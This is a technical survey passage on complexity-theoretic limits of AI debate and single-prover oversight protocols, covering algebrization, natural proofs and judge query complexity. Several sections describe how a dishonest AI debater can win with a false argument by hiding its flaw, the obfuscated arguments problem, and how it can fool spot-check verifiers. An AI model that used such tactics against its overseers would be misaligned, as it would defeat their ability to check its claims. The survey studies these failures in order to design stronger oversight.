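Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no single-prover protocol works with every oracle, so none can replace debate for every oracle. For any time limit t, they define a problem that a deterministic machine can solve in about t steps with the help of a random oracle. They show that in any single-prover protocol for this problem, the verifier must query the oracle a number of times proportional to t, so it saves at most a constant factor over solving the problem itself.

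Their problem is built from parities. In its simplest form, it asks whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of questions on a fixed list of a million. Suppose a protocol convinces the verifier of true claims with probability at least 2/3, and the verifier asks q questions. A dishonest prover can then cheat as follows.

1. It picks one of the million questions at random.
2. It runs the honest prover's program, but whenever the program asks that question, it passes on the opposite of the oracle's answer.
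3. The program now argues for the wrong parity, since one changed answer turns an odd number into an even one or the reverse.

The exchange looks exactly like an honest one with a different oracle that was just as likely as the real one. The verifier can notice the difference only if it asks the chosen question itself, which happens with probability at most q/1,000,000. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − q/1,000,000. To bring this down to 1/3, it must ask at least 333,333 questions.

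In a debate, the judge needs to ask the oracle only one question. A writes down the running parity after each of the million answers. If the final parity is wrong, at least one entry does not follow from the entry before it and the corresponding answer, and B names that entry. The judge reads the two entries and asks the oracle the question whose answer should link them.

The earlier theorem of Chang and colleagues concerned provers with unlimited computing time. Many practical proof systems use cryptography and protect only against cheaters with limited time. Barbara and colleagues showed that such systems cannot relativize either, because the cheating prover in their proof does little more work than the honest one. They also stress that their theorem rules out the protocols themselves, whatever the proof technique, so it is an impossibility theorem and not a barrier.

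The argument against a single prover assumes a random oracle, whereas human judgement has a lot of structure. It also relies on a parity, which changes whenever a single answer does, and it would be unwise to base any decision on a million fallible human judgements in that way. Chen and colleagues use both points to recover single-prover proofs for computations that tolerate some wrong answers and for oracles with algebraic structure.

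### What a single oracle leaves out

A protocol that works with every oracle can still fail in practice, because a model in which all parties share one oracle captures the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI systems. These systems may be unable to answer some questions that come up in their own debate.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, begin with the objection that, in the transcript protocol, an AI may reach its answer by steps no human can judge. They reply that human judgement is itself a computation, so people could presumably reach the same answer with at most polynomially more steps. But even a polynomial increase can make the transcript far too long to write. An AI might need only a short calculation using patterns learned in training, while a version that people can follow would be as long as the training data.

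The model therefore has two oracles, one for human judgement and one for what the debaters know. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle can answer everything the human one can, and more. Any of its answers can be broken down into a larger number of steps that a human can judge.

This suggests a recursive debate. Suppose A's calculation has 1,000 steps, and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can judge. Writing out every expansion would take a million steps. Instead, A writes out the first 1,000, B picks one, A expands only that one, and B picks a step from that expansion. A writes 2,000 steps in total, and the judge still checks only one.

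The saving disappears if B cannot tell which step to name. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. The standard example is testing whether a number is prime. If n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves the remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Suppose A claims that 91 is prime and supports this with nine sub-claims: it has no factor from 2 to 10, none from 11 to 20, and so on up to 90. Two of the nine are false, and B has to name one of them.

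B can easily factor 91. But if the number is the product of two random primes with hundreds of digits each, no known efficient algorithm can factor it, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Both debaters can run a fast test and know that A's argument contains an error, but neither can locate it. B has to guess, so A almost always wins with a false claim. This doesn't contradict DEBATE = PSPACE, where B has unlimited time and would factor the number. The same problem arose unprompted in Barnes's experiments with debate, so it isn't confined to number theory.

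Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting B test whether A knows the answers it gives. B multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of A whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Because B knows the factors, it can expose a copy that falsely claims to know the answer. This requires test questions that A cannot distinguish from real ones, and B cannot always produce them. For example, it is hard to find an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a given output. B can create such a puzzle by choosing an input and computing its hash, but if the output is fixed in advance, creating a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving it. A reader objected that A could also answer "I don't know" to every test. The reply was that B's tests would then count as evidence only if they were as hard as the real question, and that nobody knew how to formalize that assumption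 usefully.

In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, B assigns a probability to each sub-claim instead of having to find the error. A must then pick a sub-claim that B has misjudged and say whether the probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of q sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. B gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever one A picks is most likely true, so B's estimate is off by only 1/q, and A's reward is proportional to that error. If A hides the error again in the next round, the reward falls to about 1/q². A therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

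The protocol has several limitations. Its guarantee against a dishonest A holds only on average over questions. The bound on B's computing time contains the factor 2³𐞥, which is already about a billion for q = 10, so A may split a claim into only a few parts at a time. An honest A can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the conclusion only slightly. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem incorrect. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

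The protocol by Li and colleagues, whose guarantee covers every question, relies on the same stability condition. Its B only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false. It can then object if the argument is too delicate and otherwise pick a sub-claim at random with suitable probabilities. The list of intervals is as delicate as an argument can be, since a single false entry overturns the conclusion, so B can reject a long enough list without factoring anything. But B would reject the same list even if the number were prime. An honest A would then have to find a more stable argument, and for some questions it may not be able to find one efficiently.

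## Algebrization, and checking one AI when the oracle has structure

With a human judge, sumcheck fails at its last step because the verifier needs the oracle's value at a point such as (7, 20), and no real question corresponds to that point. In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson (2008) assumed that the verifier could get this value anyway. They were studying the limits of arithmetization, the technique of turning logic gates into polynomials, and found that it cannot settle P versus NP or most of the other central questions in the field. At ICML 2026, Chen and colleagues presented a protocol that uses the same assumption to check a single AI, along with other protocols for oracles without algebraic structure.

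### From a table to a polynomial

A low-degree extension of a function on bit strings is a polynomial over a finite field that agrees with the function on those strings and has low degree in each variable. Take a database with four entries, addressed by two bits x and y. It contains 1 at (0,0), 0 at (0,1), 0 at (1,0) and 1 at (1,1). Each address has a polynomial that equals 1 there and 0 at the other three addresses: for (0,0) it is (1 − x)(1 − y), and for (1,1) it is xy. Multiplying each of the four polynomials by its entry and adding the results gives

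Ã(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y) + xy = 1 − x − y + 2xy.

At the point (3, 5), which is outside the table, the four polynomials take the values 8, −10, −12 and 15. The entries at (0,0) and (1,1) are 1, so Ã(3, 5) = 8 + 15 = 23.

This extension is multilinear, meaning that it has degree at most 1 in each variable. In a large enough field, one query to a multilinear extension is enough to count the 1s in a table of any size. Modulo 101, for example, the number 51 acts as one half, because 2 × 51 = 102. At (51, 51) all four entries have weight one quarter, so four times the value there is the number of 1s in the table. Here Ã(51, 51) = 51, and 4 × 51 = 204, which is 2 modulo 101, so the table has two 1s. Because this trick does not work for extensions of degree 2 in each variable, Aaronson and Wigderson often use those instead.

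### What it means to algebrize

Let A be an oracle and Ã a low-degree extension of it. The inclusion "C is contained in D" algebrizes if Cᴬ is contained in Dᴬ̃ for every A and every Ã. The separation "C is not contained in D" algebrizes if Cᴬ̃ is never contained in Dᴬ. In both cases, only the class whose extra power makes the statement easier to satisfy gets the extension, so every theorem that relativizes also algebrizes. Another reason for giving the extension to only one class is that Aaronson and Wigderson did not know how to prove IP = PSPACE when both classes have it.

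With their definition, the proof needs only one change. A formula that describes a PSPACE machine with an oracle contains gates for A as well as AND, OR and NOT gates. When the verifier turns the formula into a polynomial, it replaces each A gate with Ã. In the last step of sumcheck, it queries Ã for the values it needs. The PSPACE machine may make only polynomial-length queries, since otherwise it could query parts of the oracle that the verifier cannot.

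### Why P versus NP needs something more

An algebrizing proof of P ≠ NP would show that NPᴬ̃ is never contained in Pᴬ. This fails when A is a PSPACE-complete problem and Ã is its multilinear extension. A machine with polynomial memory can compute any value of Ã by adding up the weighted entries one at a time. NPᴬ̃ and Pᴬ therefore both equal PSPACE, so no such proof exists.

An algebrizing proof of P = NP would have to work for the problem of deciding whether a table contains a 1. Suppose the addresses have 20 bits and a deterministic machine evaluates the table's extension Ã at 400 points, getting 0 each time. A multilinear polynomial in 20 variables has 1,048,576 coefficients, one for each table entry. Making it zero at the 400 points imposes 400 linear equations, and some solution still equals 1 at 1,048,176 or more of the addresses. For any such address w, multiplying this solution by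 the multilinear polynomial that equals 1 at w and 0 at every other address gives a polynomial that is zero at all 400 points, has degree at most 2 in each variable, and extends a table with a single 1. The machine cannot distinguish it from the extension of an empty table. The same argument applies to any number of queries below 2²⁰, so in the worst case the machine needs all 2²⁰, as many as without the extension.

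The same construction can put a 1 at all 1,048,176 addresses while keeping the 400 values at zero. An algorithm that looks up a random entry will then almost certainly find a 1, while the deterministic machine will find none. This is an obstacle to proving P = RP, where RP is the class of problems that a coin-flipping algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes". RP lies inside BPP, so proving P = BPP also requires techniques that do not algebrize. To prove the guarantee about estimating how often a network outputs 1, it will therefore not be enough to rewrite the network as a polynomial and evaluate it at unusual points if the proof uses only the polynomial's low degree.

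### A bound from communication complexity

It is harder to construct an oracle on which a randomized algorithm fails, and Aaronson and Wigderson handled many of these cases with results from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question about data split between them. Suppose Alice has the entries whose addresses begin with 0 and Bob has those that begin with 1. Any value of the multilinear extension is a weighted sum of Alice's entries plus a weighted sum of Bob's. In the four-entry example, Alice contributes 8 to the value at (3, 5) and Bob contributes 15.

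If an algorithm can answer a question about the table with T queries to Ã, Alice and Bob can run it together. For each query, one of them sends the point and a partial sum, and the other adds the rest. With 21-bit addresses and arithmetic modulo 101, each message contains 21 coordinates and one partial sum at 7 bits each, or 154 bits in total.

The problem is now to decide whether any 20-bit string z has a 1 in both halves of the table, at 0z and at 1z. An NP machine can guess z and check it with two queries. But Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved that Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of their lists, here about a million, even if they flip coins. The algorithm therefore needs at least a constant times 6,800 queries (about 1,048,576/154), and this number grows exponentially with the length of the address. So no algebrizing proof can show that NP is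 contained in BPP. The translation works for many other pairs of classes. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) applies it to a class of proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true.

### Hiding the answers in the oracle

Aaronson and Wigderson built an oracle for which every problem in NEXP has small circuits (P/poly). For example, ten NEXP-type machines that run for 2¹⁰ steps, each given all 1,024 ten-bit inputs, make 10,240 cases. The construction makes the machine accept in as many cases as possible, fixing at most 1,024 values of the extension for each. This fixes at most about 10.5 million values, and a table with 40-bit addresses has about 1.1 trillion entries, so most entries stay free. In the remaining cases, the machine rejects no matter what the free entries contain. One can therefore write all 10,240 answers into free entries without changing any answer,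 and a small circuit with their locations built in can look them up.

A proof that NEXP lacks polynomial-size circuits must use a technique that does not algebrize. Researchers already had an algebrizing proof that MA_EXP lacks such circuits. MA_EXP contains NEXP and also lets the verifier of an exponentially long witness flip coins. Aaronson and Wigderson argue that arithmetization starts from a small formula but then treats the resulting polynomial as a black box of low degree, making no further use of the formula's small size. Extending the oracle, rewriting the result in bits and extending it again does not help with P ≠ NP, no matter how many times this is repeated. Aaronson and Wigderson left open whether doing this twice could prove P = RP.

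### Later versions of the barrier

*Affine Relativization* (Aydınlıoğlu and Bach, 2017) points out that this lopsided definition does not cover most kinds of statement, and that two algebrizing theorems might together imply one that does not algebrize. For example, someone might give algebrizing proofs that a class C lies inside NEXP and that C lacks small circuits. The first proof would give C the plain oracle and the second would give it the extension, so they would not combine into an algebrizing proof that NEXP lacks small circuits. Affine relativization avoids this mismatch by giving both classes the same multilinear extension.

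Chen, Hu and Ren (2025), in *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, extended the communication method to circuit lower bounds, which Aaronson and Wigderson had not been able to do. In their problem, Alice and Bob each have a list of strings and must name a string that is not the bitwise XOR of one of Alice's strings and one of Bob's. They used the problem's difficulty to build a multilinear extension for which all problems solvable by randomized algorithms in time 2^O(n) have linear-size circuits. They also noted that every super-polynomial lower bound they knew of for general circuits algebrizes.

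Another approach restricts the oracles. Hirahara, Lu and Ren conjectured that anything current techniques can prove remains true relative to every oracle in PSPACE. IP = PSPACE fits this conjecture, because a PSPACE machine can compute such an oracle's answers itself. *The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) develops a related barrier from sparse oracles, which contain few strings of each length.

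### One prover and a low-degree oracle

Barbara and colleagues' impossibility theorem relies on a random oracle and on an output that depends on every answer. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues drop one of these conditions at a time. If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any field point, one query is enough.

The protocol uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short string that fixes a longer object, so the prover can later reveal parts of the object but cannot change it. A succinct argument lets the prover convince the verifier that it knows data satisfying some condition, without the verifier having to read the data. For a computation with S oracle calls, the protocol runs as follows.

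1. The prover runs the computation and finds a polynomial G that passes through its questions, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the next, and so on. It also computes F(z) = Ã(G(z)), which passes through the answers.
2. It commits to G and F.
3. It gives a succinct argument that the computation asks the questions in G and outputs "yes" when it receives the answers in F.
4. The verifier picks a random field element u. The prover reveals G(u) and F(u), and the verifier asks the oracle whether Ã(G(u)) = F(u).

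Suppose a computation queries the four-entry database at (0,1) and (1,1), where the entries are 0 and 1. The line G(z) = (z − 1, 1) passes through both addresses, and the oracle's values along it are F(z) = z − 1. A dishonest prover could report 1 for both entries by committing to the constant F(z) = 1 instead. If the verifier picks u = 50, the prover has to reveal the point (49, 1) and the value 1. The oracle's value there is 49, so the verifier rejects. The verifier would accept the false answer only if u were 2, which has probability 1/101.

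A false F agrees with the true one on at most S·d field elements, where S is the number of oracle calls and d is the degree of the oracle. For S = 10⁶, d = 20 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of missing a false F is about 6 × 10⁻³², assuming the prover cannot break the cryptography.

### One prover and a robust computation

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer can also change the computation's later queries. These changes do not count towards ε, but the output must stay the same despite them. For example, if one early judgement determines which half of a literature to read, an error in it may change half a million later queries.

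For robust computations, the verifier can rely on spot checks. The prover commits to the full list of oracle queries and answers, and gives a succinct argument that the computation makes these queries and outputs "yes" on these answers. The verifier then picks 2/ε random positions in the list, has the prover reveal the entries there, and checks the revealed answers against the oracle.

For a million calls and 1% robustness, the verifier checks 200 answers. If the list contains at most 10,000 errors, the output is still right. If it contains more, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,000 checks, this falls to about 1 in 23,000. The number of checks depends on ε, not on the length of the computation, so a billion calls would require the same number of checks.

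Chen and colleagues also give versions that are secure against a prover with unlimited computing time. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string and rejects if the string is far from every acceptable one. The string is the list of questions and answers, and the prover supplies the entries the verifier requests. The verifier checks the supplied answers against the oracle. It also needs a proof that the questions are the right ones, because otherwise the prover could give true answers to different questions.

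If later questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier works backwards through the levels of the computation, using one such proof for each level. A dishonest prover might try to use a slightly different list at each stage. To prevent this, the verifier requires the prover to send a checksum of each level's list at the start, and no two lists close enough to the correct one have the same checksum.

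| Setting | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions independent of earlier answers | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D | Any prover |
| ε-robust, d levels of questions | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | Any prover |
| ε-robust, spot checks | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | About log n | Polynomial-time provers |

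In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of oracle calls, and D is the length of the longest chain of gates in the circuit. A cheating prover succeeds against the first two protocols with probability at most 2^(−σ). The entries omit constants, logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the length of a question or the strength of the cryptography.

With a million calls, ε = 1% and D = 100, the term εℓD is already a million. The protocols without cryptography therefore save many human answers but little computing time. A 1%-robust computation is also 0.1%-robust, so the verifier could use ε = 0.1% instead. This would cut the term to 100,000 but require ten times as many human answers.

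### Do real oracles and tasks qualify?

Chen and colleagues suggest a database, such as a copy of the web, as a low-degree oracle. Their formal definition encodes each question as a single field element, so a database of N arbitrary entries can need a polynomial of degree N − 1. One would instead use a variable for each bit of the address, as in the four-entry example, and commit to a separate polynomial for each. The answer to the single query is a weighted sum over all N entries, so a computer that the verifier trusts has to go through the whole database, which takes little computation for a million records but a lot for the web.

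Human judgement, like any finite table, also has a low-degree extension, but computing one value of it would require a human answer to every possible question. A developer could instead train a simple model to imitate people and use a polynomial form of the model as the oracle. The guarantee would then cover only agreement with the model, so a prover could exploit questions where the model and people disagree. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards oracles that simple models can learn.

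Robustness is a more plausible assumption about human judgement, but it excludes some of the tasks that matter most for safety. One of Chen and colleagues' own examples is a long contract in which a person has to approve every passage. If one harmful clause makes the contract unacceptable, a single wrong answer changes the result. Among a million passages, 200 random checks would have a 0.02% chance of finding that clause, whereas an opponent in a debate could point to it.

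Claims about proportions fit better. Suppose the prover claims that at least half of a million studies support a conclusion. If only 40% do, the prover has to misreport 100,000 of them, ten times the 1% limit. If 49.5% do, it only has to misreport 5,000, which is below the limit, so the guarantee no longer applies. A verifier that cannot run the computation may not know how close the true proportion is to half.

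Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to formalize this. Plain repetition protects against random mistakes, but a dishonest prover can choose which answers to falsify. Suppose the result depends on each of m judgements and the computation queries each one k times. The prover needs to falsify only about k/2 of the mk answers to change one judgement, or 1/(2m) of them, however large k is. Repetition therefore gives 1% robustness only when m is at most 50.

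The spot checks also assume that an honest prover knows the oracle's answers exactly. An AI that predicts human answers with 99.5% accuracy would pass 200 checks only 37% of the time. The verifier would have to allow some mismatches, and would then need more checks to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one above 1%. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the protocols experimentally, and they list finding realistic oversight tasks that are robust as future work. The verifier also needs a description of the computation in all of their protocols, so the protocols do not cover tasks that people do not know how to carry out even in principle.

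## Natural proofs, circuit lower bounds and the number of questions a judge must ask

Relativization and algebrization limit proofs that treat part of a computation as a black box. A researcher can avoid both barriers by analyzing a circuit gate by gate, and in the 1980s this approach produced strong lower bounds for restricted kinds of circuit. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in 1994 why it had not produced similar bounds for general circuits. Nearly all of the proofs were what they called natural, meaning that they contained an efficient test for hard functions. A test like this that worked against general circuits would break much of modern cryptography.

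Circuit lower bounds are relevant to oversight because, in debate, a proof that the judge must read more than a certain number of bits would also prove that some function needs a circuit with many gates.

### What makes a proof natural

A function of n bits has a truth table with 2ⁿ entries, one for each input. A natural proof relies, openly or implicitly, on a property of truth tables that meets three conditions:

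- Constructivity: an algorithm can test a table for the property in time polynomial in 2ⁿ, the length of the table.
- Largeness: a random function has the property with probability at least 2⁻ᶜⁿ for some constant c. In most examples the probability is close to 1.
- Usefulness: no function with the property has small circuits.

To show that a particular function lacks small circuits, it is then enough to show that it has the property.

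The standard example is the proof that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. AC0 circuits have polynomial size and constant depth, and their AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. The proof fixes most of the input bits. With a suitable choice of bits and values, the circuit's output becomes constant while some bits are still free, but parity still depends on every free bit.

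For n = 20, one example is the property that no way of fixing ten input bits makes the function constant. There are about 189 million ways to fix ten bits, and a computer can try them all. Each leaves 1,024 entries of the truth table, and in a random function these all agree with probability 2⁻¹⁰²³. So almost every function has the property, including parity.

Many published proofs do not look like this, because they use some special feature of the function they are about. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) describes how one can often "naturalize" such a proof by extracting from it a more general property that is both large and constructive. "Natural proof" is a looser notion than "natural property" because nobody can list in advance all the ways of doing this, so the theorems are about natural properties.

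### How a natural property breaks a pseudorandom function

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions indexed by a secret key. Anyone with the key k can compute fₖ(x) quickly, but no efficient test that queries fₖ without the key can distinguish it from a truly random function. The survey *Pseudorandom Functions* names message authentication as perhaps the most natural application. The sender attaches a tag computed from the message and the key, and a forger would have to predict the value of a function that looks random.

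Suppose someone finds a natural property that half of all functions have and that is useful against all polynomial-size circuits. A tester receives a black box containing either fₖ for a random key or a truly random function.

1. The tester puts every possible input to the box and writes down the truth table. For n = 20 this takes 1,048,576 questions.
2. It tests the table for the property. If the test takes time (2ⁿ)², this is about 10¹² steps.
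3. If the box contains fₖ, the result is always "no". Wiring the key into the program for f gives a small circuit for fₖ, and no function with a small circuit has the property.
4. If the box contains a random function, the result is "yes" half the time.

The tester has told the two apart. This counts as a break even though it took 2ⁿ questions, because the key can be much longer than the input. Suppose that breaking the function with an m-bit key should take time 2 to the power √m. With m = n⁴, the function still has polynomial-size circuits and should resist attack for 2 to the power n² steps. For n = 20 that is 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, but the natural property breaks it in 2⁴⁰. This margin also allows largeness to be as weak as 2⁻ᶜⁿ, because the tester has time to repeat the experiment 2ᶜⁿ times.

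So if pseudorandom functions with this level of security exist, no natural proof can show that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits. Unlike Baker and colleagues' oracle barrier, this one depends on an assumption, but most cryptographers accept it. In *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* (2012), Ryan Williams calls natural proofs self-defeating because a natural proof of a weak lower bound provides an algorithm that refutes stronger lower bounds people also believe.

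In one case, the discrete logarithm problem, the limit on natural proofs holds without a hardness assumption. The problem is to find the exponent a, given g and the remainder when gᵃ is divided by a prime. Viola (2009) notes in *Natural Proofs* that no natural proof can show that this problem needs exponential-size circuits. If the problem is that hard, one can build secure pseudorandom functions from it. The natural property used in the proof would break those functions, which would give smaller circuits for discrete logarithms than the proof allows.

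The barrier also applies to quite weak circuits. *Number Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions* describes a pseudorandom function that takes about as much computation as two modular exponentiations. TC0 circuits can compute it after some preprocessing of the key. These circuits have constant depth, like AC0 circuits, but also contain gates that output 1 when a majority of their inputs are 1. A natural proof against TC0 would therefore break a plausible cryptographic function.

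### Lower bounds that are not natural

The three conditions suggest how a proof might avoid the barrier. In 1985 Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates need more than polynomial size to detect large cliques, such as the 300 mutual friends in Fortnow's example. The property he used applies only to functions that such circuits can compute, and a random function is almost never one of them, so largeness fails. *Almost-natural proofs* (2008) shows that slightly weakening largeness breaks Razborov and Rudich's argument, and that useful properties then exist under their own assumption about pseudorandomness.

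Diagonalization avoids largeness in a different way, because it constructs one hard problem without proving anything about random functions. The lower bound for MA_EXP from the previous section was proved this way. Aaronson thinks diagonalization should also let the November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP evade the natural proofs barrier.

Williams combined diagonalization with an algorithm to prove that NEXP contains a problem that polynomial-size ACC0 circuits cannot solve. ACC0 is AC0 with added gates that check whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by some fixed number. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) still describes his result as the best explicit lower bound of its kind. His argument, explained next, uses the problem of deciding whether three colours are enough for the enormous map that a network N describes.

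1. Assume that small ACC0 circuits can solve every problem in NEXP. It follows that whenever a valid colouring exists, there is one that a small ACC0 circuit can describe, by taking the number of a country and returning its colour.
2. A nondeterministic machine guesses this circuit. It combines the guess with an ACC0 version of N into a single circuit, which outputs 1 on any border where both countries have the same colour.
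3. The machine must confirm that this circuit never outputs 1. Trying all inputs takes about 2ⁿ steps. Williams found an algorithm for ACC0 circuits that beats exhaustive search by more than any polynomial factor.
4. Every problem that nondeterministic machines can solve in time 2ⁿ reduces to map colouring with almost no loss. All of these problems would therefore have noticeably faster nondeterministic algorithms, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem for such machines.

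The hard problem comes from the hierarchy theorem, which is proved by diagonalization, and the argument does not apply to a random function. Williams later showed that any proof that a class like NEXP lacks small circuits yields a constructive and useful property, so it can avoid the natural proofs barrier only in the same way, by failing largeness.

### The best explicit bounds

For problems in NP and circuits of unrestricted depth, progress was much slower. Nearly every bound comes from gate elimination, which *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) calls the most successful known technique. Parity is the simplest case. In any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes the parity of n bits, some input bit can be fixed to a value that makes at least three AND or OR gates redundant, leaving a circuit for the parity of the other n − 1 bits, or its negation.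 Repeating this shows that parity needs at least 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved this bound in 1974, and it is exact.

A lower bound depends on which gates are permitted. Parity, for example, takes only n − 1 gates if XOR gates are allowed. The record lower bound was about 5n for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates (counting only the gates with two inputs), and for circuits that may use every two-input gate except XOR and its negation. For circuits that may use any two-input gate, the record was 3.1n, which Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved in 2022.

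The second record rose several times in 2026. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Om Swostik Mishra and Rahul Santhanam raised it to 3.5n, the figure that Chukhin and colleagues cite, and then to 4n − O(log n). The paper's own lower bound, for 3-SAT, is about 2.43n.

The first lower bound on general circuits for an explicit problem in P that grows faster than any multiple of n came in November 2026, although much stronger bounds had long been known for larger classes such as MA_EXP. The problem is element distinctness, deciding whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication contains the key step, for a kind of network related to circuits, and Or Zamir and Williams pointed out that it implies a bound for ordinary circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself,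 2026) proves this implication in the proof checker Lean. For a list of 2ʷ items with 2w bits each, n bits in total, there is a constant η > 0 such that any circuit needs more than (n·w^η − 3n)/4 gates once w is large enough. This bound grows like n(log n)^η. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) extends it to certain encodings of the satisfiability problem, which is in NP.

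The proof does not give a value for η, so nobody can say how large w must be. For example, a list of 32,768 items with 30 bits each has w = 15 and about a million bits in total. The formula gives a negative number for this list unless η is above 0.4.

Williams's method of turning algorithms into lower bounds has also produced a superlinear bound. In October 2025 the best bound was still linear even for Eᴺᴾ, the problems solvable in time 2^O(n) with an oracle for 3-SAT. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) credits OpenAI with a bound proportional to n√(log n) for a problem in this class, at infinitely many input lengths. All of these bounds are still far below the superpolynomial bound that would separate P from NP.

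### How many bits the judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues introduced debate query complexity (DQC) in *Debate is efficient with your time* to measure how much of a debate the judge has to look at. For a yes-or-no function f of n bits, Prover 0 argues that the answer is 0 and Prover 1 argues that it is 1. Both see the input, and they take turns writing one bit at a time. The judge then reads ℓ bits from the input and the transcript, choosing each position based on the bits already read, and declares a winner. DQC(f) is the smallest ℓ for which the honest prover can win on every input, whatever the other prover writes. The provers have unlimited computing time, and the transcript can be any length.

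The lower bound comes from counting the positions the judge might read. A judge who reads ℓ bits has one possible first question, at most two second questions (one for each answer to the first), at most four third questions, and so on, for a total of at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions. If an input bit is not among them, changing it cannot change which prover is able to win. So when f depends on all n bits, 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, and ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. For n = 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, reading 20 bits covers at most 1,048,575 positions, which is one too few, so the judge must read at least 21.

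Letting the judge flip coins hardly reduces the number of questions it must ask. For each bit i, take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different answers, and let each prover argue honestly for the input on which it is right. The resulting transcript could have come from either input, so the judge must read bit i to tell them apart. A judge who asks fewer than log₂ n − 3 questions can reach fewer than n/8 positions, so it cannot tell apart the inputs in at least 7/8 of the pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such a judge is wrong at least 7/16 of the time on average over these inputs, so an error rate of 1/3 requires at least 17 questions for a million-bit input.

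The upper bound uses the transcript protocol on a circuit with s gates. Prover 0 writes down every gate's value, and Prover 1 names one gate. The judge reads that gate's address, its value and the values of its two inputs. Prover 1 wins if the gate's value is not what the gate would compute from its two input values, or if the gate is the output gate and its value is 1. Otherwise Prover 0 wins.

If f(x) = 0, Prover 0 can write the true values, and Prover 1 has no error to point out. If f(x) = 1, Prover 0 must either write 1 at the output gate or make a mistake at some gate, and Prover 1 names that gate. So DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3. The judge only compares three bits with the gate's truth table, so the protocol works for any two-input gates, including XOR.

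| Function of 2²⁰ bits, depending on all of them | Bits the judge must read at least | Bits that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Is any bit 1? | 21 | 21 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 21 | 23 |
| Any function with 8n gates | 21 | 26 |
| Any function with n² gates | 21 | 43 |

In the first row, Prover 1 writes the 20-bit address of a bit that equals 1, and the judge reads the address and the bit stored there. In the second row, a circuit of 2²⁰ − 1 XOR gates computes the answer.

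The same trick reduces how much the judge must read in any debate with an efficient judge. The judge's program can be written as a circuit of polynomial size. After the original debate, Prover 0 writes out the value of every gate in that circuit, and Prover 1 names one gate. If the circuit has n³ gates, the judge reads 63 bits for a million-bit input, no matter how much of the original transcript the program would have read. Every problem in PSPACE has a debate with an efficient judge, and therefore has DQC of order log n. The same is true of problems in PSPACE/poly, the class obtained by also giving the judge polynomial-length advice for each input length.

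The converse also holds. A judge who reads a·log₂ n bits can reach fewer than nᵃ positions, so a table of polynomial size can describe everything the judge might do and serve as the advice. The debate may be enormously long, but the provers can skip any round that the judge never reads. An honest prover does this by assuming some reply from its opponent, say 0, and continuing from there. The pruned debate has polynomial length and an efficient judge, which puts the problem in PSPACE/poly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thus show that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of problems with DQC of order log n.

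Most functions are outside this class. A counting argument shows this, much like the one that shows most functions need huge circuits, because there are more functions than there are judges who ask few questions. Almost every function of 20 bits has a DQC of at least 16, while the minimum for a function that depends on all 20 bits is 5. As with circuits, it is hard to prove such a bound for a specific function.

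### Why a higher lower bound is hard to prove

Suppose a researcher proves that for some problem in NP the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits. If s is the size of the smallest circuit, then

log₂ n + 6 ≤ DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3,

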